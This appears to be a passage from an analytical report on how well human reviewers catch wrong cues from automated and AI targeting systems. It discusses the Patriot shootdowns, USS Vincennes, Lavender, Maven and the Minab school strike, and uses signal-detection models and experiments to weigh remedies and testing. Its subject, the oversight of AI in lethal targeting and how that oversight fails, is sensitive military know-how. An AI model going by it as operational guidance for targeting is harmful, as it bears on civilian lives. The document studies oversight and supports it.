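Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while The Cove reports three minutes between the computer's classification and the jet's destruction. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the ministry's inquiry judged that the computer would have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But if the target had really been a missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

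If losing the battery and losing a friendly jet were equally bad, the crew should have fired only if a missile was more likely than not. Nobody refused to fire, because the crew believed the cue and the rules favoured firing. Their training gave them little reason to doubt the cue, since it covered generic threats and not how to recognise a false alarm. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the jet while following its self-defence rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures.

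Eleven days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, retells the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Its launchers were on standby and could not fire, so a commander ordered the crew to make them ready. The commander meant this only as preparation, but the computer was in automatic mode and launched as soon as they were ready. The standby setting had been acting as a veto, and the order removed it without anyone deciding to shoot.

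John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the human side of these incidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned crews from operators into monitors, while the Army trained them mainly through routine drills that taught them to react fast and trust the system. Good monitoring takes more expertise than following a drill, because the monitor has to recognise the rare case in which the computer is wrong. His explanation fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to judge whether an apparent textbook threat was real.

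According to SpaceNews, a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. A larger role for operators would have helped White more than the Tornado crew, since a person did approve the shot at the Tornado. The board also criticised the poor performance of the equipment used to tell friends from enemies. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes its remark that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise". Commanders could therefore have warned crews that a missing friendly reply meant little.

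### The USS Vincennes

Crews can also kill people by overlooking correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. But the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and sending a civilian transponder code.

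The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The mistaken identification began with the crew, who in effect produced the target cue, although the computer held evidence against it. One operator reported a military transponder code, probably because his equipment was still set to listen near the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft shared with airliners. Others then reported that the aircraft was descending. The inquiry suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led them to unconsciously distort what they saw.

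The captain had access to that evidence, but the large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so somebody had to read the numbers on a smaller display and compare them over time. A crew member suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. A sailor had checked the airline timetable but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

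The flight lasted about seven minutes, during which the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The captain let the aircraft come within about ten nautical miles while the ship sent radio warnings that got no answer. He had reason to fear waiting longer. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not fired at the approaching jet.

The inquiry did not show that the crew consciously distrusted Aegis. They expected an attack and seem to have misread or ignored data that did not fit. If an armed force responded to the Patriot shootdowns by telling crews to doubt their computers, it could make this kind of error more common, because the Vincennes crew gave their computer too little weight.

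### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, software that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. By their account, the army knew from a check of several hundred cases that about 10% of the marks were wrong, but still let staff approve strikes on low-ranking suspects after about 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

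The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target. If the process worked that way, the 20-second check may have been only the last of several. But a database can also work as a target cue if it ranks people by how closely they resemble militants and staff work down the list. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much checking took place, and neither the officers' memories nor the army's written procedure is enough to establish that.

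The remaining answers depend on whether the officers' accounts are accurate. A refusal would have risked little compared with one by the Patriot crew, because many of the suspects were at home and the army could have watched them for longer. However, the officers described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Checking that the target was a man gave the reviewer some independent evidence, but it could expose an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. If one in ten wrong marks was on a woman, the check would catch at most 10% of the errors. It could not distinguish a militant from a civilian man with a similar name or an old phone.

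Reviewers would need to catch 50% of wrong cues to halve the number of wrongful approvals, whatever the error rate. Halving the *share* of approvals that are wrong, from 10% to 5%, would require them to catch at least 53%, and more if they also refused some correct cues. It is harder to estimate how many real militants they would spare in the process. The table applies the standard model to 37,000 cues, of which 3,700 are wrong.

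| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Wrong people approved | Real militants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0% | 0% | 3,700 | 0 |
| Has a d' of 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 1,850 | about 2,200 |
| Has a d' of 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 1,850 | about 10,300 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1,850 | 16,650 |

Refusing this often is rational for the reviewer with a d' of 1.5 if a wrongful strike is about three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and for the reviewer with a d' of 0.5 if it is about eight times as bad. Many people would accept either ratio when the alternative to a strike is to keep watching a house.

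The 10% figure also leaves out some deaths because it covers only people whom Lavender wrongly marked. The officers told Abraham that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant, and that some strikes hit homes the target had already left. In those cases, Lavender could have marked the right person and the strike could still have been a mistake or, to its critics, indefensible. A reviewer who checked only the person's identity would not catch these problems.

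Less is known about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. The Israeli military confirmed in November 2023 that it used the Gospel, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A person who simply copied the machine would also produce a complete match.

### How volume shortens the review

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but with AI produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. If one team handled every target, that increase would cut its time for each from about a week to about 14 minutes, even if it worked around the clock.

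The time per cue depends on staffing as well as on the machine:

time per cue = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of cues

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. Fifty analysts working eight-hour days would finish in about half a day. If they spent six minutes on each person, they would still finish in just over nine days. If the officers' account is accurate, the short review was a choice about staff and urgency, not one the software forced.

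How much a longer review helps depends on whether it reveals anything new. If each extra second adds an equal amount of independent evidence, sensitivity (d') rises with the square root of time, as precision does when a scientist averages repeated measurements. The next table is based on the assumptions that a reviewer has a d' of 1.5 after three minutes, that 90% of cues are right and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

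| Time per cue | Hours to review 37,000 cues | d' | Best catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 1 minute | 617 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 6 minutes | 3,700 | 2.1 | 51% |

A rational reviewer with 20 seconds would approve almost every cue. With six minutes, the same person would stop half of the errors and refuse only about 2% of the correct cues. More cues for the same staff mean more errors and less time to catch each one. If the number of cues rises from 1,000 to 9,000, each review shrinks from three minutes to 20 seconds and wrongful strikes rise from 76 to 900, almost twelvefold.

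When the evidence is a single photograph or a score, more time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find another source. The strike on a school in Iran suggests how much a second source matters.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military used the Maven Smart System throughout its 2026 war with Iran. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a speech in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed munitions and lines of attack. In this report's terms, Maven gave fire cues as well as target cues.

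Little public data exists on how often Maven's cues are right. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. An analyst who is that much more accurate than Maven should be able to catch many of its errors. If 60% of cues are right and the analyst judges independently with a d' of 2, which corresponds to 84% accuracy, the best policy rejects 79% of wrong cues and 12% of right ones. However, the Pentagon figures are too old to describe the 2026 system, and they concern recognising objects in images.

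On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 (Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). In September, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and another on the town of Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

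The best-supported explanation is that the target data was out of date. A preliminary military investigation found that Central Command had used coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a person familiar with the finding cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Officials and others also described a probable intelligence error to the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

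AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. Critics inferred from the damage to civilian buildings across Iran that the military had relied too much on AI, and some blamed AI for the Minab strike within days. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. They said that AI at that time mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his opinion, as the Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 23 October.

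Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search public records faster than people can, but this is true only if someone has set the system up to make those checks. According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The changes suggest that Maven had not been doing these things well enough before. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases by itself.

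A lack of time was probably not the immediate problem. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have looked over the whole list of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 50 reviewers each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get 36 minutes. An internet search takes less than that, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who saw only the latest image and the old database entry would have had little reason to doubt the target.

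The two days could therefore pass without anyone consulting independent evidence. If Maven recommended the site, it would have been repeating the database, and a reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found no discrepancy. The reviewer would have had the same problem if people chose the site without Maven. Either way, the error came before the step at which someone could refuse. A list can also become less accurate while the software stays the same. If 1% of its buildings become civilian each year and nobody updates it for a decade, almost 10% of its entries will be wrong.

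Refusing the strike would have done very little harm, because the building could not move. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for one. If a wrongful strike on a school is 1,000 times as bad as postponing a strike on a real military building, reviewers should approve only targets that they are more than 99.9% sure are military. Relatedly, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects the idea that old data made the strike a blameless mistake.

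Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned Albergotti that people may rely too much on machines and cut human review short. Witnesses told Congress in September that a human's approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Summers argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed and should redesign how they oversee targeting. These warnings are plausible because reviewers have less time for each target as the number of targets grows, but Minab is weak evidence for them until the Pentagon shows how long anyone spent reviewing the target and what that person saw.

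### The vetoes nobody counted

Even a well-documented disaster doesn't show how good a veto is unless we also know how often operators refused to fire. During the 2003 invasion, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles as well as the two friendly jets, Fox News reported from the Defense Science Board's summary. Two of the 11 known hits, or 18%, were on friendly aircraft. If crews had also refused 20 false cues, they would have caught 20 of 22 errors, or 91%. If they had refused none, the hits would have been the same, but their catch rate would have been zero.

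Wrongful vetoes are even harder to count, because nobody may check a refused cue. Records of approvals can also mislead. If a commander approves a strike on a man wrongly marked as a militant, the army may count the dead man as a militant, which makes both the machine and the reviewer look more accurate than they were.

Neither the sample behind Lavender's 10% figure nor any log of approvals and refusals is public. For Maven in Iran, there are no public counts of the cues it gave, the cues people refused or the cues that proved wrong. A US official told the Associated Press that the military knew almost immediately that the site of the school in Minab had been struck, according to a July reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings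 that month. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked again for a publication date. Even a full account of Minab would describe only one wrong approval, and calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many wrong targets reviewers took off the list.

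## What makes people catch more wrong cues?

The easiest way to raise the catch rate is to order operators to refuse more often. If an operator with a d' of 1.5 moves the cutoff from −0.71 to 0.75, the catch rate rises from 24% to 77%, while the wrongful veto rate rises from 1% to 23%. The operator is no better at telling right cues from wrong ones, even though the catch rate rises by more percentage points. It is fairer to judge a remedy by whether it raises d' or only shifts the cutoff. A shift can still be worth making if the cutoff was in the wrong place, for example because the operator overestimated the cues' reliability.

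### Judging without seeing the AI's answer

One proposal is to stop showing people the AI's answer before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. In this method, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

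The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

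The difference came from the one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The d' values in the table are calculated from the two rates above them.

| When the AI and the first person disagreed | First person, after seeing the advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 66% | 29% |
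| d' | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The tree mostly made people veto the AI less often and barely changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Over all cases, it lowered the wrongful veto rate by about 10 points and the catch rate by about 12. Accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time, so per 1,000 answers there were about 80 fewer wrongful vetoes and 27 more accepted errors. The tree would be the worse choice if accepting an error were more than three times as bad as vetoing a right answer, as many people would say it is for a strike on a house.

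Berger and colleagues explain the result with a signal detection model. Let p be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. When people disagree with the advice they see, they accept a share h of it if it is right and a share f if it is wrong. Then

accuracy with advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

accuracy of the tree = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

In both equations, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the third covers cases where only the AI is. The tree replaces both advice-taking rates with p, so people need to be good at the task itself but don't need to be good at judging advice.

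Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With the rates in the table, advice gives 75% accuracy, and the model predicts 83% for the tree. But the model assumes that people and the AI err independently. In the data, the second person sided with a wrong AI more than half the time, probably because the cases that misled the AI also misled people. With the second person's actual rates, the tree's accuracy in this example drops to 80%. The model still correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons.

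Under the tree's rule, an armed force fires on a vehicle the AI has cued unless both people refuse. It could instead use a stricter rule and fire only if both approve. The next table assumes two reviewers with a d' of 1.5, no bias towards either answer, and independent errors.

| Rule | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 77% | 23% |
| Fire unless both refuse | 60% | 5% |
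| Fire only if both approve | 95% | 40% |

Both two-person rules raise d' to about 1.9, because the second reviewer adds evidence. The stricter rule suits a target that the force can keep watching, and the looser one suits an incoming missile, if there is time for two reviews.

These methods take considerable time. In the datasets, the tree required a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. Hiding the AI's answer could take far longer. A reviewer who sees only cued vehicles already knows what the AI decided, so the force would have to mix in uncued ones. In the town, reviewing the AI's 140 cues takes seven hours at three minutes each. Adding 140 uncued objects doubles that, and a blind review of all 1,000 objects takes 50 hours. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not use these methods.

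When there is time, the best analysts should do the second review. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when a top performer broke the ties, but about one point worse when another poor performer broke them.

### Telling people how often the cues are right

Navies use software to mark possible mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether telling people about the software's errors helps. Seventy people at a Canadian university searched sonar images for artificial mines the researchers had inserted. In some blocks, a simulated aid drew a box around suspected mines. Half the images in these blocks contained a mine. The aid had two settings, both with a d' of 2.0 and 83% accuracy. At one setting, it made 6 false alarms and 11 misses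 per 100 images, and at the other, 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants which setting the aid had and what false-alarm rate to expect.

The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. The informed participants kept nearly the same criterion for reporting a mine at both settings, and they trusted the aid more, but they were not significantly better at distinguishing mines from the seafloor. When the aid was prone to false alarms, both groups were worse at this than in their second block without the aid. The researchers calculated the criterion from all images, with and without boxes, so their results don't show how many wrong boxes people rejected.

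A false-alarm rate also doesn't directly show how often the aid's boxes are right. Participants who heard that the aid would give false alarms on 24% of mine-free images still had to work out that 79% of its boxes were right. At the lower setting, 87% were right.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared ways of giving people such information. Sixty students steered a simulated swarm of drones and used an imperfect automated detector to look for people in photographs. They had to leave the steering display to check the photographs. Each group learned a different set of figures about the same detector. The table gives the results for the less reliable of the detector's two versions.

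| Figures the students received | Followed an alarm without checking | Trusted silence without checking | Correct detection decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability: 74% | 32% | 47% | 84% |
| PPV 54%, NPV 92% | 18% | 84% | 86% |
| Hit rate 87%, correct rejection rate 69% | 33% | 38% | 85% |

The only statistically significant difference was in how students responded when the aid gave no alarm. Students who knew the predictive values stopped checking photographs that the aid had probably cleared correctly, which left more time for steering. Students who received the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest combined scores. Presenting reliability as predictive values therefore helped students manage their time, but the study found no effect on detection accuracy or on how often they followed alarms blindly.

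How a cue's reliability is stated matters because an operator needs to know how likely a target is to be present after a cue, and a hit rate doesn't show that without the base rate.

Confusing the AI's hit rate with its PPV would be dangerous in the town, where the AI marks 90% of targets but only 32% of its cues are right. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, an operator who mistook the 90% for the PPV would catch 24% of the wrong cues instead of 89%. Correcting the mistake would cut wrongful shots from 72 to 10, but the operator would refuse 18 real targets instead of one. The operator's d' would stay at 1.5, so the improvement would come entirely from a shift in criterion.

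Most of the evidence on disclosure fits this description, including the rifle-aid experiments by Wang, Neyedli and their colleagues. However, Du and colleagues note that some of Neyedli's displays also raised sensitivity. Commanders can easily disclose a PPV, preferably as a count such as "32 of every 100 cues", since people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages. They would have to update it as conditions changed.

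### Cues that show how likely they are to be right

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a near-certain detection looks the same as a doubtful one. A *likelihood alarm* has graded warnings, such as yellow for "possibly" and red for "almost certainly". Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared the two in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, using 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students had to decide whether to repair containers that an alarm had marked as faulty. They couldn't inspect the containers, and they also had to do sums to order supplies.

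All three versions of the alarm had a d' of 1.7 and marked 68 of every 100 containers. The binary version showed red for all 68, of which 43% were faulty. The version with two warning levels showed red for 16 (88% faulty) and yellow for 52 (29% faulty). The version with three levels split those 52 into 18 amber warnings (50% faulty) and 34 yellow ones (18% faulty).

The rates below are estimates. They assume that students could not tell right warnings from wrong ones of the same colour.

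| Alarm | Warnings that students acted on | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 44% | 44% |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 73% | 40% |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 77% | 31% |

Graded alarms clearly pass the test here, because the catch rate rose without a rise in the wrongful veto rate. The students had no evidence of their own, so the whole improvement came from information that the binary alarm left out.

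Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the three-level alarm's advantage. The students ignored nearly every yellow warning, so they may have treated the system as a binary alarm with a stricter threshold. A plain alarm that marked only the 34 red and amber containers might then have worked as well. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett and others (2017) that tested another graded display, in which rings on a simulated sonar screen showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

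A graded cue also helps only with errors that the AI scores as doubtful. The students acted on all 16 red alarms, including about two that were wrong, so they caught none of those errors. If a load of drainpipes looks so much like a launch tube that the AI gives it a top score, the red box will make the operator less likely to refuse. An armed force would need to check that the scores match how often the marked objects are real targets, and repeat the check on unfamiliar terrain.

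### Who sets the AI's threshold?

System designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach. Knocton and colleagues write that target recognition systems typically have low thresholds too, but that the settings of operational systems are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many false alarms a particular crew gets.

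A lower threshold makes the AI miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms, so the operator's job changes from confirming likely targets to searching for a few real ones among many false ones.

The next table applies the three settings from the first section to the town, which has 50 targets among 1,000 objects. The operator has a d' of 1.5, weighs both kinds of mistake equally and uses the best cutoff for each setting.

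| AI's setting | Cues | Hours of review at three minutes a cue | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Wrongful shots | Targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (75% hits, 3% false alarms) | 66 | 3.3 | 71% | 18% | 8 | 19 |
| Middle (90% hits, 10% false alarms) | 140 | 7 | 89% | 40% | 10 | 23 |
| Lenient (97% hits, 25% false alarms) | 286 | 14.3 | 96% | 62% | 8 | 32 |

The lenient setting has the worst result despite having the highest catch rate. The AI cues almost every launcher, but so few of its cues are right that the operator has to demand strong evidence and also refuses most of the launchers. With only 3.3 hours, the unit's reviewers would have three minutes per cue at the strict setting and about 42 seconds at the lenient one, and the shorter time would also make their judgements worse.

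If losing a target were ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the middle threshold would do better than either the strictest or the most lenient one. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how the force weighs the two kinds of mistake. A designer who tests the AI without an operator may choose badly. In an experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek (2012), cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, a stricter threshold made people more willing to follow alarms without increasing the number of faults that person and machine together missed.

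### A second source, and the time to use it

Adding evidence from another sensor is the most direct way to raise d'. Consider an operator with a d' of 1.5 and a PPV of 0.9, where missing a wrong cue is as bad as vetoing a correct one. At the best veto threshold, an equally good second sensor with independent errors raises the catch rate from 24% to 51%, and the wrongful veto rate only from 1% to 2%.

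The second source helps only if operators use it. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students in a simulated chemical plant could spend about eight seconds checking an alarm against data that always gave the right answer. When only 10% of alarms were right, students checked nearly all of them and responded correctly 98% of the time. When 90% were right, students obeyed most alarms without checking and so accepted many of the false ones. They responded correctly 87% of the time, but would have reached 90% by obeying every alarm.

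Extra work reduced checking more than a slower check did. Students checked only slightly less often when a check took about 14 seconds. But at a PPV of 0.7, students with two tasks checked most alarms, while those with a third task obeyed most alarms without checking. These comparisons involve different groups of students, but they suggest that relieving a reviewer of other duties may help more than speeding up the software. The check was always right, so each extra check could stop a wrong response without causing a wrongful veto. Checks made with an ordinary drone camera can be wrong, so they could also cause wrongful vetoes.

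Huegli and colleagues describe a procedure, used at some airports, in which every bag that sets off the explosives alarm goes straight to a second inspection. Another screener then opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosives. The person at the X-ray screen cannot clear the alarm, and so cannot veto it by mistake. The second screener also has evidence that the X-ray software lacked.

A targeting unit could similarly require a look from another sensor after each cue, before anyone may approve or refuse an engagement. This would slow every engagement, so it would suit strikes on buildings but not missile defence. It would also fail if the second source drew on the same database as the first, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

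### Practice and experience of failures

Practice at recognising targets can help people more than an aid does. In the mine experiment, participants got 70% of images right in their first block without the aid and 84% in their second. With the aid, they got 81% or 82% right. Their sensitivity rose, so their skill had improved. If an armed force cuts recognition training to pay for a detector, its operators could become less able to catch the detector's errors.

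Training can also expose people to a machine's failures, but the effects are harder to predict. The Australian officer trainees who noticed a mistake in the AI's labels often stopped trusting the labels altogether, which is a change of criterion. To raise d', trainees would also have to learn to tell wrong cues from right ones, for instance by comparing images of launchers and the lorries that the AI confuses with them.

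The best evidence that experience helps comes from people who learned about errors as they worked, such as the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study who got feedback on a strong aid, and the people in the complacency experiments whose machine varied in reliability. Neither result shows whether a course before deployment has a lasting effect.

There is reason to doubt that it would. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model trust as ordinary memory. In their model, people judge a machine by recalling similar past experiences, and how easily they recall one depends on how often and how recently it happened:

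strength of a memory = log(sum of t^(−d) over all past occurrences) + random noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence and d is the rate of forgetting (unrelated to d'). If d is 0.5, a common choice in such models, a failure that an operator saw 100 days ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one from yesterday. The model's estimates of a machine's reliability resembled those of people who had used it. If the model is right, an operator who saw ten staged failures in training and then 200 correct cues in the field would soon expect the next cue to be right, so the training would need regular refreshers.

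### Explanations

Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong when the AI explained its answers, although many designers hope explanations will help people catch more errors. They examined 16 versions of explained advice, with more than 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people. Some versions highlighted the words in a review that had most influenced the AI, and one described the features of a skin lesion in a dermatologist's terms. The dermatologists in the study were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

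Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, who collected the beer and book review data in 2021, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

The hotel reviews suggest that even an explanation with no information in it can have this effect. On their own, people could barely tell fake reviews from real ones (51% accuracy), while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored about seven points below the confirmation tree. People who also saw a random heat map did about as well as the tree. The heat map couldn't have helped them judge the reviews, so they had probably followed the AI more often. That improved their accuracy because this AI was good, but they would also have accepted more of its errors. A plain statement of the AI's accuracy worked better still,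 raising results to six points above the tree's.

The Israeli study of strike decisions has the same problem. More detail made people less averse to the AI, but it is unclear whether it helped them spot its mistakes.

An explanation is more likely to raise d' if it gives the operator a fact to check. A heat map over an image of a truck shows which pixels influenced the AI, and an operator who sees what looks like a launch tube highlighted may find the cue more convincing even if the object is a drainpipe. In the simulated drone search that Lebiere and colleagues modelled, the display showed how many sensors a cue was based on and how old their data were. A reviewer of the Minab target who saw that the entry was years old would have had a reason to ask for a new image. Lebiere and colleagues warn that an enemy could exploit such displays, for example by degrading the machine's performance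 while the display still indicates that it is working normally.

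## How could a veto be tested, and do current rules require it?

An armed force that tries one of these remedies can't tell from combat records whether it worked, because often nobody finds out whether a refused cue pointed to a real target. The force needs a test in which the examiners already know which cues are correct.

### Known answers and real crews

The examiners first collect recordings of objects they can identify with certainty, such as footage of their own launchers and lorries on exercise. They run the AI on the recordings and keep both its correct and its wrong cues. They use the AI's own errors because the lorries that fool it look more like launchers than most lorries do. Drawing boxes around random lorries would be quicker, but people would find those wrong cues too easy to reject.

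Some test cases should involve other kinds of error, such as an outdated database entry like the one that apparently led to the strike in Minab, or advice to fire at a real launcher beside a school bus. Examiners should score each kind separately, because a crew that spots every load of drainpipes may never question a database entry.

A test should use the crews who will operate the weapon, with the same additional duties and time limits they would have in battle. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, about 340 a day, and credits its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. The higher number is a better guide to the pace of a test, because reviewers also spend time on cues they refuse. The AI's reliability should stay as steady as it would in the field, because mixing good and bad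 versions could make crews more alert than usual. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that steady accuracy had the same effect as in the complacency experiments.

To find out how the AI's cue affects people's judgement, the examiners also need an unaided group with the same training. Both groups see the same objects in the same plain frames, and the examiners tell both what share of the framed objects are targets. The only difference is that one group knows an AI chose the objects. The table shows two invented results for crews with the AI.

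| | Non-targets refused | Real targets refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided crew | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |
| First crew with the AI | 60% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Second crew with the AI | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

Both crews with the AI have a catch rate of 60%. The first can tell targets from non-targets as well as the unaided crew can, but it approves more readily. Clearer instructions could correct that. The second has become worse at telling targets from non-targets, perhaps because it looks less carefully, and instructions would not fix this.

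### How many wrong cues does a test need?

A catch rate from a small test can be wrong by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of wrong cues)

If a crew catches 48 of 60 wrong cues, its measured catch rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Halving that range requires four times as many wrong cues.

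When the AI is accurate, wrong cues take a long time to collect. The table shows how long it takes to find 60 wrong cues at three minutes per cue.

| PPV | Cues needed for 60 natural errors | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 60,000 | 3,000 |

The formula also holds only if the 60 judgements are independent. If six operators judge ten wrong cues each, a single careless operator can affect a sixth of the results. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one operator's judgements, the 60 judgements give as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the margin grows to 14 points. Testing many operators on a few wrong cues each is therefore better.

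Comparing two groups takes even more cases. Examiners would need about 290 wrong cues in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the AI has lowered a catch rate from 80% to 70%. Exposing a bad veto takes far fewer. A crew that catches 80% of errors would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time, so a score that low is strong evidence that the crew's true rate is below 80%.

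### The trouble with planted errors

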